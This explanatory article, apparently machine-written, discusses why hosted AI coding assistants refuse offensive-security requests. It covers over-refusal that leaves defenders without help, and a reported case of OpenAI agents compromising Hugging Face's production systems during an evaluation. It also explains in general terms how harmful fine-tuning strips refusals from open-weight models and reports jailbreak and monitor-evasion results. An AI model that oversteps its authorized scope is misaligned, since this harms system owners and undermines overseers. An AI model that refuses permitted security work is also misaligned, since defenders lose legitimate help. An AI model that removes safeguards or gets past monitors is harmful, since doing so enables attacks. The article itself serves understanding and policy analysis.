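# Why AI coding assistants refuse offensive-security requests, and how fine-tuning removes refusals from open models

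## Code assistants, open models and refusals

An AI coding assistant is a language model connected to tools that let it read, write and run software. Two of the best known, Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, use models that stay on the company's own servers. They refuse many requests for code that could be used to attack a computer system, including some from people whose job is to defend such systems. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Many of those models also refuse such requests, but users can train them further, and a small amount of training can remove the refusals.

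Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code describes a tool that reads a codebase (the source files of a project), edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps that follow when a user types "fix the authentication bug": the assistant searches for the relevant files, reads several of them, makes coordinated edits and runs the tests. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes the limits on a similar agent. By default, Codex has no network access, a sandbox typically confines it to the current project, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask the user. These limits control what the agent may access or change, whereas refusals come from how the developer trained the model. A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or the essential part of a request.

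### How a coding model is made

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages, which overlap in practice. The first large stage is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, including source code, and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The model learns much of its information about software, including how software fails, during pretraining.

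Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, so the developer next trains it to follow instructions, using pairs of an instruction and a good response. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) gives the example of a request for a function that sorts a list of strings by length, which the training data would pair with code that does so. It also mentions Qwen2.5-Coder, a model family with both base and "Instruct" versions. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones. For code, a good answer can be one that passes its tests.

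Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically write a detailed policy, then train models to refuse or flag requests using human and synthetic data derived from it, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). This training can resemble the instruction stage. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes Mify-Coder, a small code model whose developers combined harmful requests, general requests and examples of secure code in one supervised mix. They varied the proportions because too much safety material makes a model refuse harmless questions. *PurpCode* (2025) describes training a code model in two steps, first on safety rules and then with reinforcement learning. Each step made the model's code more secure and reduced unnecessary refusals.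 General coding ability changed little, rising by 3% on one standard test and falling by 3% on another.

Developers add refusal behaviour late in training, when the model has already learned a good deal about the subject it declines to discuss.

### Attack code in ordinary security work

Defenders routinely write and study attack code. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, under contract, to find the weak points before someone else does. A malware analyst takes apart a captured malicious program to learn what it does and how to remove it. A programmer who receives a report of a flaw usually checks whether it is real by triggering it.

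*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages of that last job and illustrates each with an old flaw in PHP, a language for building websites. A security analysis explains the flaw, in this case how poor error handling in a function that reads compressed files could make the program write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept demonstrates the flaw, here by making PHP crash under a memory checker. An exploit puts the flaw to use, and a public exploit for this one opens a remote command line on an affected server. Public collections of such code use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

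The middle stage, the proof of concept, causes the most difficulty. Some proofs of concept only make a program crash, while others leave an attacker with almost no work to do. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts score each one from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning the least work remained to turn it into a usable attack. They then gave working proofs of concept to two models and asked for full exploits. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with the proof of concept and on 15 without it. At level 3 the proof of concept helped it less, raising successes from 14 to 17 of 24. MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26 at level 4 and from 11 to 18 at level 3. The samples are small, but the results support the idea that requests of the same kind can carry very different risks. Judging that risk is also hard. Any two of the experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and they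 agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

The wording of a request does little to distinguish defenders from attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) points out that an analyst who asks how a "persistence mechanism" works (the means by which malware survives a restart) uses nearly the same words as someone who wants to build one. Requests whose answers would serve a defender and an attacker equally well are called dual-use. Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for the flaws on a standard industry list, which may be a routine check or the first step of a break-in.

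### Why the words do not reveal consent

A user might ask an assistant to find out which services are running on the machines in a range of network addresses. The usual method is a port scan, which tries to connect to the numbered entry points of each machine and records which ones respond. Administrators routinely scan their own networks this way, but attackers also scan networks that belong to other people. Nmap's *Legal Issues*, the legal guide that accompanies the best-known free scanner, advises users to get written authorization from the network's representatives first, and notes that for a penetration test this belongs in the Statement of Work. The most important fact about the request is therefore whether the user has authorization, but the assistant has never seen the contract, and a user without one could still claim to have it.

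Even people with far more context than a coding assistant can misjudge whether someone is entitled to run a scan. Nmap's guide describes the case of Scott Moulton, a consultant who maintained the emergency-call system of Cherokee County, Georgia. In December 1999, Moulton scanned some networks because he was concerned about a new connection to a police department, and the scan reached a web server that a competing firm maintained. The firm asked about the scan, was told it was a security test, and went to the police. Moulton was arrested, lost the contract and ran up six-figure legal bills before a court found that the scan had broken neither the federal nor the state computer law at issue. The criminal charges also ended without a conviction. The parties disagreed about whether Moulton was entitled to run the scan, not about what the scan was.

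A missing agreement does not prove bad intent either. The non-profit Shadowserver scans the entire IPv4 internet every day, so it cannot ask each owner beforehand. It sends free warnings to network owners who subscribe. Shadowserver's *Is scanning legal?* presents this work as a way to make the internet safer for everyone.

When a model relies on the user's stated purpose, its decision can depend on that statement rather than on the requested action. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical actions on a cloud storage system, with different opening words, and three leading models refused one and carried out the other. They conclude that a policy should look at the technical substance of a request, since a malicious user can lie about the purpose. This sensibly removes an easy way around the rules, but it cannot distinguish a contracted tester from an attacker when both ask for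 the same scan. Linder and colleagues accept that intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone, and that an attacker can split a large job into small requests that each look harmless. Closing either gap takes information beyond a single message, such as the account's history or a check on who holds it.

### Fine-tuning and its loss

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In its standard form each example consists of a request, *x*, and an answer, *y*, which the computer breaks into tokens (words or pieces of words) *y₁, y₂, …, yₙ*. For every position in the answer the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is a single number for how badly the model predicted the example answer:

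L(θ) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and p is the probability the model gives to a token, given the request and the part of the answer already written. The correct next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training makes small changes to the weights to lower the total loss, which makes the example answers more probable. Other answers become less probable because the probabilities at each position add up to one.

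Defenders also use this procedure. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) describes using the same loss, which counts only the answer's tokens, to train three open code models to explain vulnerabilities.

The formula is the same whatever the answer says. The loss falls as refusing becomes more likely if the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and as complying becomes more likely if they pair those requests with answers that fulfil them. Training on the second kind of example is harmful fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the responses a user submits serve as the training targets, so untrusted data can pull the model away from the behaviour its developer taught it.

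The argument from the formula shows that fine-tuning can remove refusals as well as add them, but not how many examples removal takes or whether the model still writes good code afterwards. Safety training often includes reinforcement learning, so harmful fine-tuning does not simply reverse the developer's steps. But safety training and harmful fine-tuning change the same weights, and the second starts from the weights the first produced. Harmful fine-tuning also needs far fewer resources than pretraining. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, though the aim was to improve the models' reasoning.

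### What a provider controls, and what it gives up

A company that keeps its weights private sells access to a system that includes the model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The provider of a hosted assistant knows which account sent a request, and can inspect the request before it reaches the model and the answer before the user sees it. It can also suspend the account or replace the model. A check outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests, is a system-level safeguard, and it works whether or not the model itself would have refused.

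Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all the safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers. An open-weight model runs on the user's hardware, where the developer cannot see accounts, requests or answers. Developers sometimes release a content filter alongside the model, but the user decides whether to switch it on. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says such filters have some value against accidents and unsophisticated misuse but "can be trivially disabled". Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the user can change. The developer can slow the model's spread by stopping further downloads, and it can publish a safer replacement, but it cannot recall the copies already made.

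There are still good reasons to publish open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute credits them with greater transparency, wider testing for faults and less concentration in the market. More immediately, defenders can use them when other models refuse to help. Saebo and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked leading models for help with the response, but the models refused critical parts of the work. The company switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself, because no provider could then refuse its requests.

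Fine-tuning offered as a service falls in between. The customer supplies examples and the provider runs the training. Tian and colleagues study this case, where the customer controls the data but the provider controls the training objective and can build protections into it. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls both the data and the training objective.

### Willingness, ability and permission

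People discussing refusals often confuse willingness, ability and permission. Willingness is whether the model attempts the task, and ability is whether the result works. Permission is whether this user may have this help. It comes from the provider, whose rules govern the use of the assistant, and from the owner of the target, whose consent makes a test legitimate.

Whether a model complies with a request does not show whether it can do the task. A model may agree to write an exploit and produce code that does nothing, so a high compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils) can overstate the danger if the test only looks for the absence of a refusal. Saebo and colleagues therefore record compliance and success separately. When they can check a proof of concept or exploit, they run it against both the vulnerable software and a repaired version. A proof of concept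 that also "works" on the repaired version has not demonstrated the flaw. A model that refuses may still be capable of the task, and developers can check this by testing a version that does not refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and so the same abilities, but they differ in what users are permitted to do with them. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain work in cybersecurity and biology, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Verified access of this kind moves part of the decision out of the conversation, where anyone can claim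 anything. This is useful because, according to the system card, Mythos 5.1 accepted "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Such a claim can make the model more willing to help even though it gives the user no new permission.

Even when a provider has verified that a customer is a genuine security firm, it still does not know whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a particular scan. Harmful fine-tuning makes a model more willing to help but gives its user no permission. A refusal or block is a mistake, called a false refusal, when the provider's own rules allow the request.

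## What providers forbid, and their reasons

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the rules for Claude, including Claude Code. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Its section "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization" lists eight kinds of use, most of which Anthropic forbids only when the user lacks permission.

| What users may not do with Claude | Condition in the item's own wording |
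|---|---|
| Find or exploit vulnerabilities | Without the system owner's authorization |
| Gain access to systems or raise their own privileges, by technical attack or by deceiving people | The access or privileges are unauthorized |
| Make or install tools that intercept communications or monitor devices | Without the system owner's authorization |
| Develop persistent remote-access tools that operate below a system's normal security levels | The tools are unauthorized |
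| Make automated tools that compromise many systems | Without authorization |
| Bypass logins, endpoint protection or monitoring | Without authorization |
| Make or distribute malware, ransomware or other malicious code | None |
| Carry out denial-of-service attacks, or develop tools for them or for managing botnets | None |

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a website or network so that real users cannot reach it, often with traffic from a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines. On their own, the last two items would stop a company from using Claude to write a program that floods its own test server, or a malware sample to check its antivirus software.

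The section's closing paragraph avoids that result by exempting "security research, testing, or tool development" on systems that the user owns or operates, or with the owner's authorization. It also exempts work under an authorized bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, or under a vulnerability disclosure policy. The work must be legal in every case. The exemption applies to the whole section, so it covers malware and denial-of-service tools too.

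An exemption based on the owner's consent is harder to apply to writing malware than to scanning for vulnerabilities. A scan has a target whose owner can agree to it, but a programmer can write malware before choosing a target. Read literally, an exemption for tool development on the user's own systems would let anyone write ransomware on their own laptop, and the ban would mean very little. A more sensible reading, which Anthropic does not spell out, is that the owner's consent has to cover the machines on which the code will run. This would allow a tester to write a sample for a client's laboratory, but would not allow someone to write the same sample to sell.

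The exemption also applies only to its own section. A separate section on fraud bans phishing content, including websites that imitate legitimate pages, and mentions malware again. It has no exemption for research. Companies often hire testers to send their staff fake phishing messages, and the fraud section's wording appears to forbid Claude from helping, even when the client has agreed.

Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans installing malware "without authorization", but bans commands that attempt privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than the account should have) with no such condition. The usage policy does the reverse, applying the condition to privilege escalation but not to malware. Anthropic has described the help page as supplementary to the policy, so the policy should prevail, but a tester who reads only the help page would be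 misled about both rules.

The policy also separates the rules from the automated checks that enforce them. Anthropic tells users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", and that people whose work falls under its cyber safeguards can apply for adjusted access. Anthropic therefore accepts that its safeguards block some work that its rules permit. Likewise, an answer from Claude does not show that the rules allowed the request.

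### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024, covered unauthorized access under privacy. Anthropic created a separate section on computer systems in September 2025 because, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025), tools such as Claude Code, which can act on a computer, had introduced risks of "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks". The company said it still supported security work such as finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent.

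In 2025, this section of Anthropic's usage policy was headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems", according to *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. It already listed malware and denial-of-service tools. The current version adds "Without Authorization" to the heading, which makes the principle clearer, but neither of those items has its own authorization condition. This fits Anthropic's statement in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it intended most of the changes to clarify existing rules.

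The changes to enforcement are more substantial. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the two versions. In 2025 Anthropic said it might act against an account if it learned of a violation, and it now says it may act if it suspects one. It also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use, to throttling, suspension and termination. The older text said blocks happen "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", which implied that anyone whose input was blocked had broken the policy. A penetration tester now has less reason to worry about a single block, but could lose an account because a series of legitimate requests looked suspicious.

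On 8 December 2026 Anthropic banned users from developing new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, and from solving the mathematical problems on which its security depends, according to its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. The matching safeguards apply even to customers whom Anthropic has verified for security work. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, and warns that they may block some permitted research in fields such as number theory. The owner's consent, which a company can give for an attack on its own server, is of little use as a test here because nobody can authorize an attack on a cipher on behalf of everyone who relies on it.

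### Other providers and open-weight licences

OpenAI's rules depend less on the owner's consent. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that gives vetted users more help with security work but still prohibits data exfiltration (copying data out of a system), "malware creation or deployment", and "destructive or unauthorized testing". As written, this forbids creating malware for any purpose and running a destructive test even if the owner has asked for one.

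Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or damage to other people's infrastructure. It does not mention authorization by the infrastructure's owner. Google says it may make exceptions for purposes such as education and science, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. A contracted tester therefore depends on Google's discretion. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests and edits code, has a more permissive rule, which it wrote in 2021 for code that people store and share on its site. The rule forbids direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, and expressly allows dual-use security research, including exploits. Copilot runs on models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so a model may still refuse a request that GitHub's rule permits.

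Licences for open-weight models range from detailed restrictions to almost none. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 (2024) includes a use policy that bans creating malware and removing the model's safety measures, which would cover harmful fine-tuning. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are standard software licences that let people use and modify the work for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. Fine-tuning the refusals out of an Apache-licensed Qwen2.5-Coder model therefore does not break its licence.

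Providers differ even more in their ability to enforce these rules than in how they word them. Anthropic and OpenAI can see requests and limit or close accounts. Meta could end a user's licence and sue, but it would first have to find out what the user had done with a private copy. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no use restrictions to enforce under these licences. Criminal law on unauthorized access applies whichever model a person uses, but prosecution usually comes after the harm.

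Rules for hosted models can also vary between customers. Anthropic says it may adjust its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

### Why providers refuse

A simple inequality shows how the main reasons for refusing fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, *h* the extra harm if the assistant helps an attacker, and *b* the benefit if it helps a legitimate user. Refusing does more good than harm when

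p × h > (1 − p) × b

If one request in a hundred comes from an attacker, refusing is worthwhile only if *h* is more than 99 times as large as *b*. Providers do not publish such figures, and nobody could measure them precisely, but each of the providers' arguments concerns one of these quantities.

One argument is that the model cannot check authorization, as with the port scan. OpenAI makes the same point about the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The argument is sound, but it only shows that *p* is above zero. Nmap's developers cannot check authorization either, yet they give their scanner to everyone. Uncertainty about the user justifies a refusal only if answering the wrong person could do a great deal of damage.

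Providers also cite the scale of their services. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets customers' own programs send requests. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, explains that this access would have let customers automate the model at scale. Automation tends to increase *h* more than *b*, because an attacker can aim one working method at thousands of networks, while most defenders have only their own to protect. The number of users is a weaker argument by itself, because more users means both more attackers and more defenders, so both sides of the inequality grow together.

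A third argument is that the provider will have to answer for misuse. Providers do not usually present this as legal liability, and Anthropic makes users responsible for what the agents they build or deploy do. The pressure comes largely from the provider's own commitments and reputation. Goldman reports that OpenAI has promised to release models it rates as high-risk only with safeguards. This pressure helps explain why companies refuse, but it is a poor guide to whether they should, because a company that considered only harm to itself would refuse too much. A provider suffers when its model helps in a well-known attack, whereas an unnecessary refusal mostly harms the defender, who loses time.

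Competition and complaints give providers reasons to loosen their restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by expanding its programme for vetted defenders, one tier of which offers a general model without its system-level cyber safeguards.

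The argument that rising capability justifies refusals has the most evidence behind it. In capture-the-flag security contests, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Because the flaws are planted for players to find, the scores are weak evidence of how models would perform against well-defended networks, but they do show that the relevant skills are improving fast. Greater capability raises the benefit to defenders as well as the harm from attackers, so it strengthens the case for refusing only where the harm grows faster. OpenAI tries to identify that point with a set of capability levels.

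### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sets out what the company will do as its models acquire dangerous abilities. Both cybersecurity definitions refer to zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High if it can develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened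 target when given only a general goal. The main differences are that a Critical model can attack a broader range of systems and can do alone what a High model might only help a skilled team do.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, this level requires additional safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added classifiers that watched for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. It also opened its verified-access programme. OpenAI classified the model as High as a precaution, saying at the time that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks.

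High soon became the usual rating for OpenAI's new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, applies it to all three models in that family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The safeguards attached to the rating therefore affect ordinary customers.

The Critical level affects work inside OpenAI before any release. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and introduced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Refusals protect against customers who ask for attacks, while these measures also guard against theft of the weights and attacks that the model might start without being asked.

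OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach Critical and the most capable it had broadly deployed. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. In practice, a model at that level could be released under certain conditions. OpenAI made Astra harder to jailbreak (talk out of its refusals) and trained it so that the company could make it refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools.

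OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates the company's specialist security models on the same scale, with GPT-5.6 Cyber at High and GPT-6 Cyber at Critical. OpenAI automatically monitors the use of API models at both levels and may temporarily limit a customer's access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses they will send requests from.

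The levels give outsiders a stated standard for judging the company's decisions. But OpenAI wrote the definitions, decides which level a model has reached, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing Astra, but the decision to release the model remained its own. The levels also don't determine who may use a model. GPT-6 Astra is on general release, while GPT-6 Cyber is limited to approved customers, even though both are rated Critical.

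### Attackers with other options

Critics can reply that capable attackers do not need a hosted assistant because they can write their own tools, buy them from other criminals or run an open-weight model on their own machines. They can add that defenders who follow the rules lose useful help. In the inequality above, *h* is the extra harm the assistant's help makes possible. If an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere, *h* is close to zero and a refusal mainly hurts defenders.

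In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that misuse "may be viable from any frontier model in the industry". Two months later, it predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It also concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". OpenAI says it aims instead at "slowing misuse" while supporting legitimate research. It wants defenders to get the most capable models first, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

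This reply works only while hosted models are ahead of the alternatives and defenders use that time, so it supports some restrictions much better than others. An attacker can get a port scanner or an explanation of old malware from many places, so refusing to provide either achieves little. A zero-day exploit for a hardened system is much harder to find elsewhere, and a new method of breaking a common cipher may not exist anywhere else. On this reasoning, restrictions should be tightest on the newest abilities and should loosen as open-weight models catch up.

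If every provider decided its refusals were pointless because a competitor would answer anyway, attackers could choose among the best models. OpenAI says it works with other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on a shared understanding of the threats. This cooperation can discourage hosted providers from offering weaker safeguards than their competitors, but it cannot control copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

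The objection also depends on attackers choosing their tools carefully, but some use hosted services despite the rules, which gives the provider a chance to notice them and close their accounts. Anthropic cited its own report on malicious uses of Claude when it introduced the section on computer systems in 2025.

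## How hosted assistants block requests and admit verified users

A request to Codex or Claude Code can fail at several points. The model may decline it because of its safety training. If the model starts to answer, a classifier may stop the answer before it reaches the user. The provider may instead offer a weaker model, or suspend an account whose requests look suspicious when taken together. Providers loosen some of these controls for verified users.

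### How training produces refusals

Preference learning trains a model to produce answers that a judge would choose over the alternatives, whereas the loss described earlier trains it to copy example answers. OpenAI used preference learning in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and other developers have since adopted variants.

The judges, who may be people or another model, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts the judge's choice:

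P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the judge is predicted to choose each one half the time, and when the scores differ by 2 points, the judge is predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. If the judges follow a policy against helping to steal passwords, they will choose answers that refuse such requests, and the reward model will learn to give those refusals high scores.

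The developer next trains the assistant to earn high scores. Pursuing the score alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of the judges. The assistant might learn, for example, to refuse anything that mentions a password. So the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's, and β sets how strongly to penalize that difference. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

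Suppose the earlier model refused a harmful request 10% of the time, and that refusing scores 4 points more than complying. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 55, and the model refuses 86% of the time. With β = 2, the odds rise only about sevenfold, and it refuses 45% of the time. A heavier penalty (higher β) preserves more of the earlier model's skills, but also more of its willingness to help with any request, including harmful ones.

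Like the fine-tuning loss, this objective can also make refusals rarer, if the judges prefer answers that comply.

A model trained on preferences learns the rules only indirectly, from the choices of judges who know them. Developers therefore also train models on the written rules, which can cover requests unlike any of the training examples. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also applies those principles to compare answers. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from 2024, teaches a model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

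Older safety training mostly taught models to either help fully or refuse, which works badly for dual-use requests. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training for "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as the policy allows. A user who asks for a working exploit might get an explanation of the flaw and a way to fix it, but no attack code. OpenAI can count that answer as a success even though a tester who needed the exploit would count it as a refusal, so the same answers can look very different in figures for safe completions and figures for refusals.

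Coding assistants take actions as well as produce text, so training on text alone is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training models in simulated working environments, some built from real security-related traffic, to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. OpenAI also trains its models on jailbreak attempts. Astra has a stricter refusal policy for higher-risk accounts, which excludes most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows.

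### How often models refuse malicious requests

OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 family, the report that accompanies the models, gives cybersecurity safety scores out of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, scored 0.981 on examples from real traffic and 0.998 on synthetic ones. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.928 and 0.975. OpenAI does not name the metric beside these results, but the biology scores in the same card measure how often the model avoided giving disallowed help.

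High scores on jailbreak tests are easy to misread, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. OpenAI says some of the higher jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

For jailbreak tests, which are harder for the models, OpenAI collected adversarial requests for cybersecurity help and recorded how often each model refused with no system-level safeguards in place.

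| Model | Cyber jailbreak attempts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI had instructed other models to write requests that would defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were bound to do badly. Newer models might also have simply learned to recognise the attacks, so OpenAI sensibly took half the requests from an attacker model whose output it had not used in training. Astra still failed in about one of every twelve attempts.

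### Checks outside the model

OpenAI runs a two-stage check on conversations with its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. A small, fast classifier first determines whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology. Most programming questions should need no further check. Messages that do concern those topics go to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to compare the assistant's answer with a list of threats and block the answer if it is too risky.

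Some OpenAI models also have activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers inside the network while it writes. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while another check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or removes it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns differ.

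These checks are stricter than the model's own training, so they can block a request that the model would have answered. For users without verified access, OpenAI uses them to block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws into one attack.

In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6, the system caught 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity conversations and 94.8% of the risky biology ones. OpenAI chose difficult cases, including borderline ones from real traffic, so the system may well do better on ordinary misuse. The published results leave out false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether a higher catch rate would be worth having. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that they can get in the way of harmless users.

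A model's refusals and a separate monitor can together let through far fewer jailbreak attempts than either would alone. If a model lets through 41% of attempts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a monitor misses 19.4% of those, about 8% get past both. This calculation combines figures from two different tests and assumes that the two layers fail independently. They may not, since a prompt that gets past one language model could easily get past another. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals and the classifiers separately to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

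The length of a serious attack also helps the defence. OpenAI expects real help with an intrusion to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who got past the safeguards half the time would succeed ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without adjustment, removes this advantage, so OpenAI concentrates its testing on such jailbreaks.

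In an automated search that took more than 700,000 hours of processor time, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a security benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

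The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, had more success. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

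Results for Astra were better. Four private firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. However, OpenAI used its privileged access to the model's reasoning to find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, then added protections against them. This evidence suggests that the safeguards make misuse take more time and effort, and that how well they work depends on how quickly the provider fixes them.

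### Rerouting, delays and suspensions

A provider can also respond to a suspicious request by having a less capable model answer it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, sending suspicious requests to GPT-5.2 and showing the switch in its logs. A weaker model's help should be less useful to an attacker, but defenders whose tasks needed the stronger model also got worse help. They could miss the switch at first, because some versions of the software did not yet notify users.

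OpenAI gave users more control with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's help page on the additional checks, Codex tells the user that a request needs more time and offers to retry it with the faster but less capable GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than switching models silently. If the check finds the answer unsafe, the user sees a message saying the content can't be shown.

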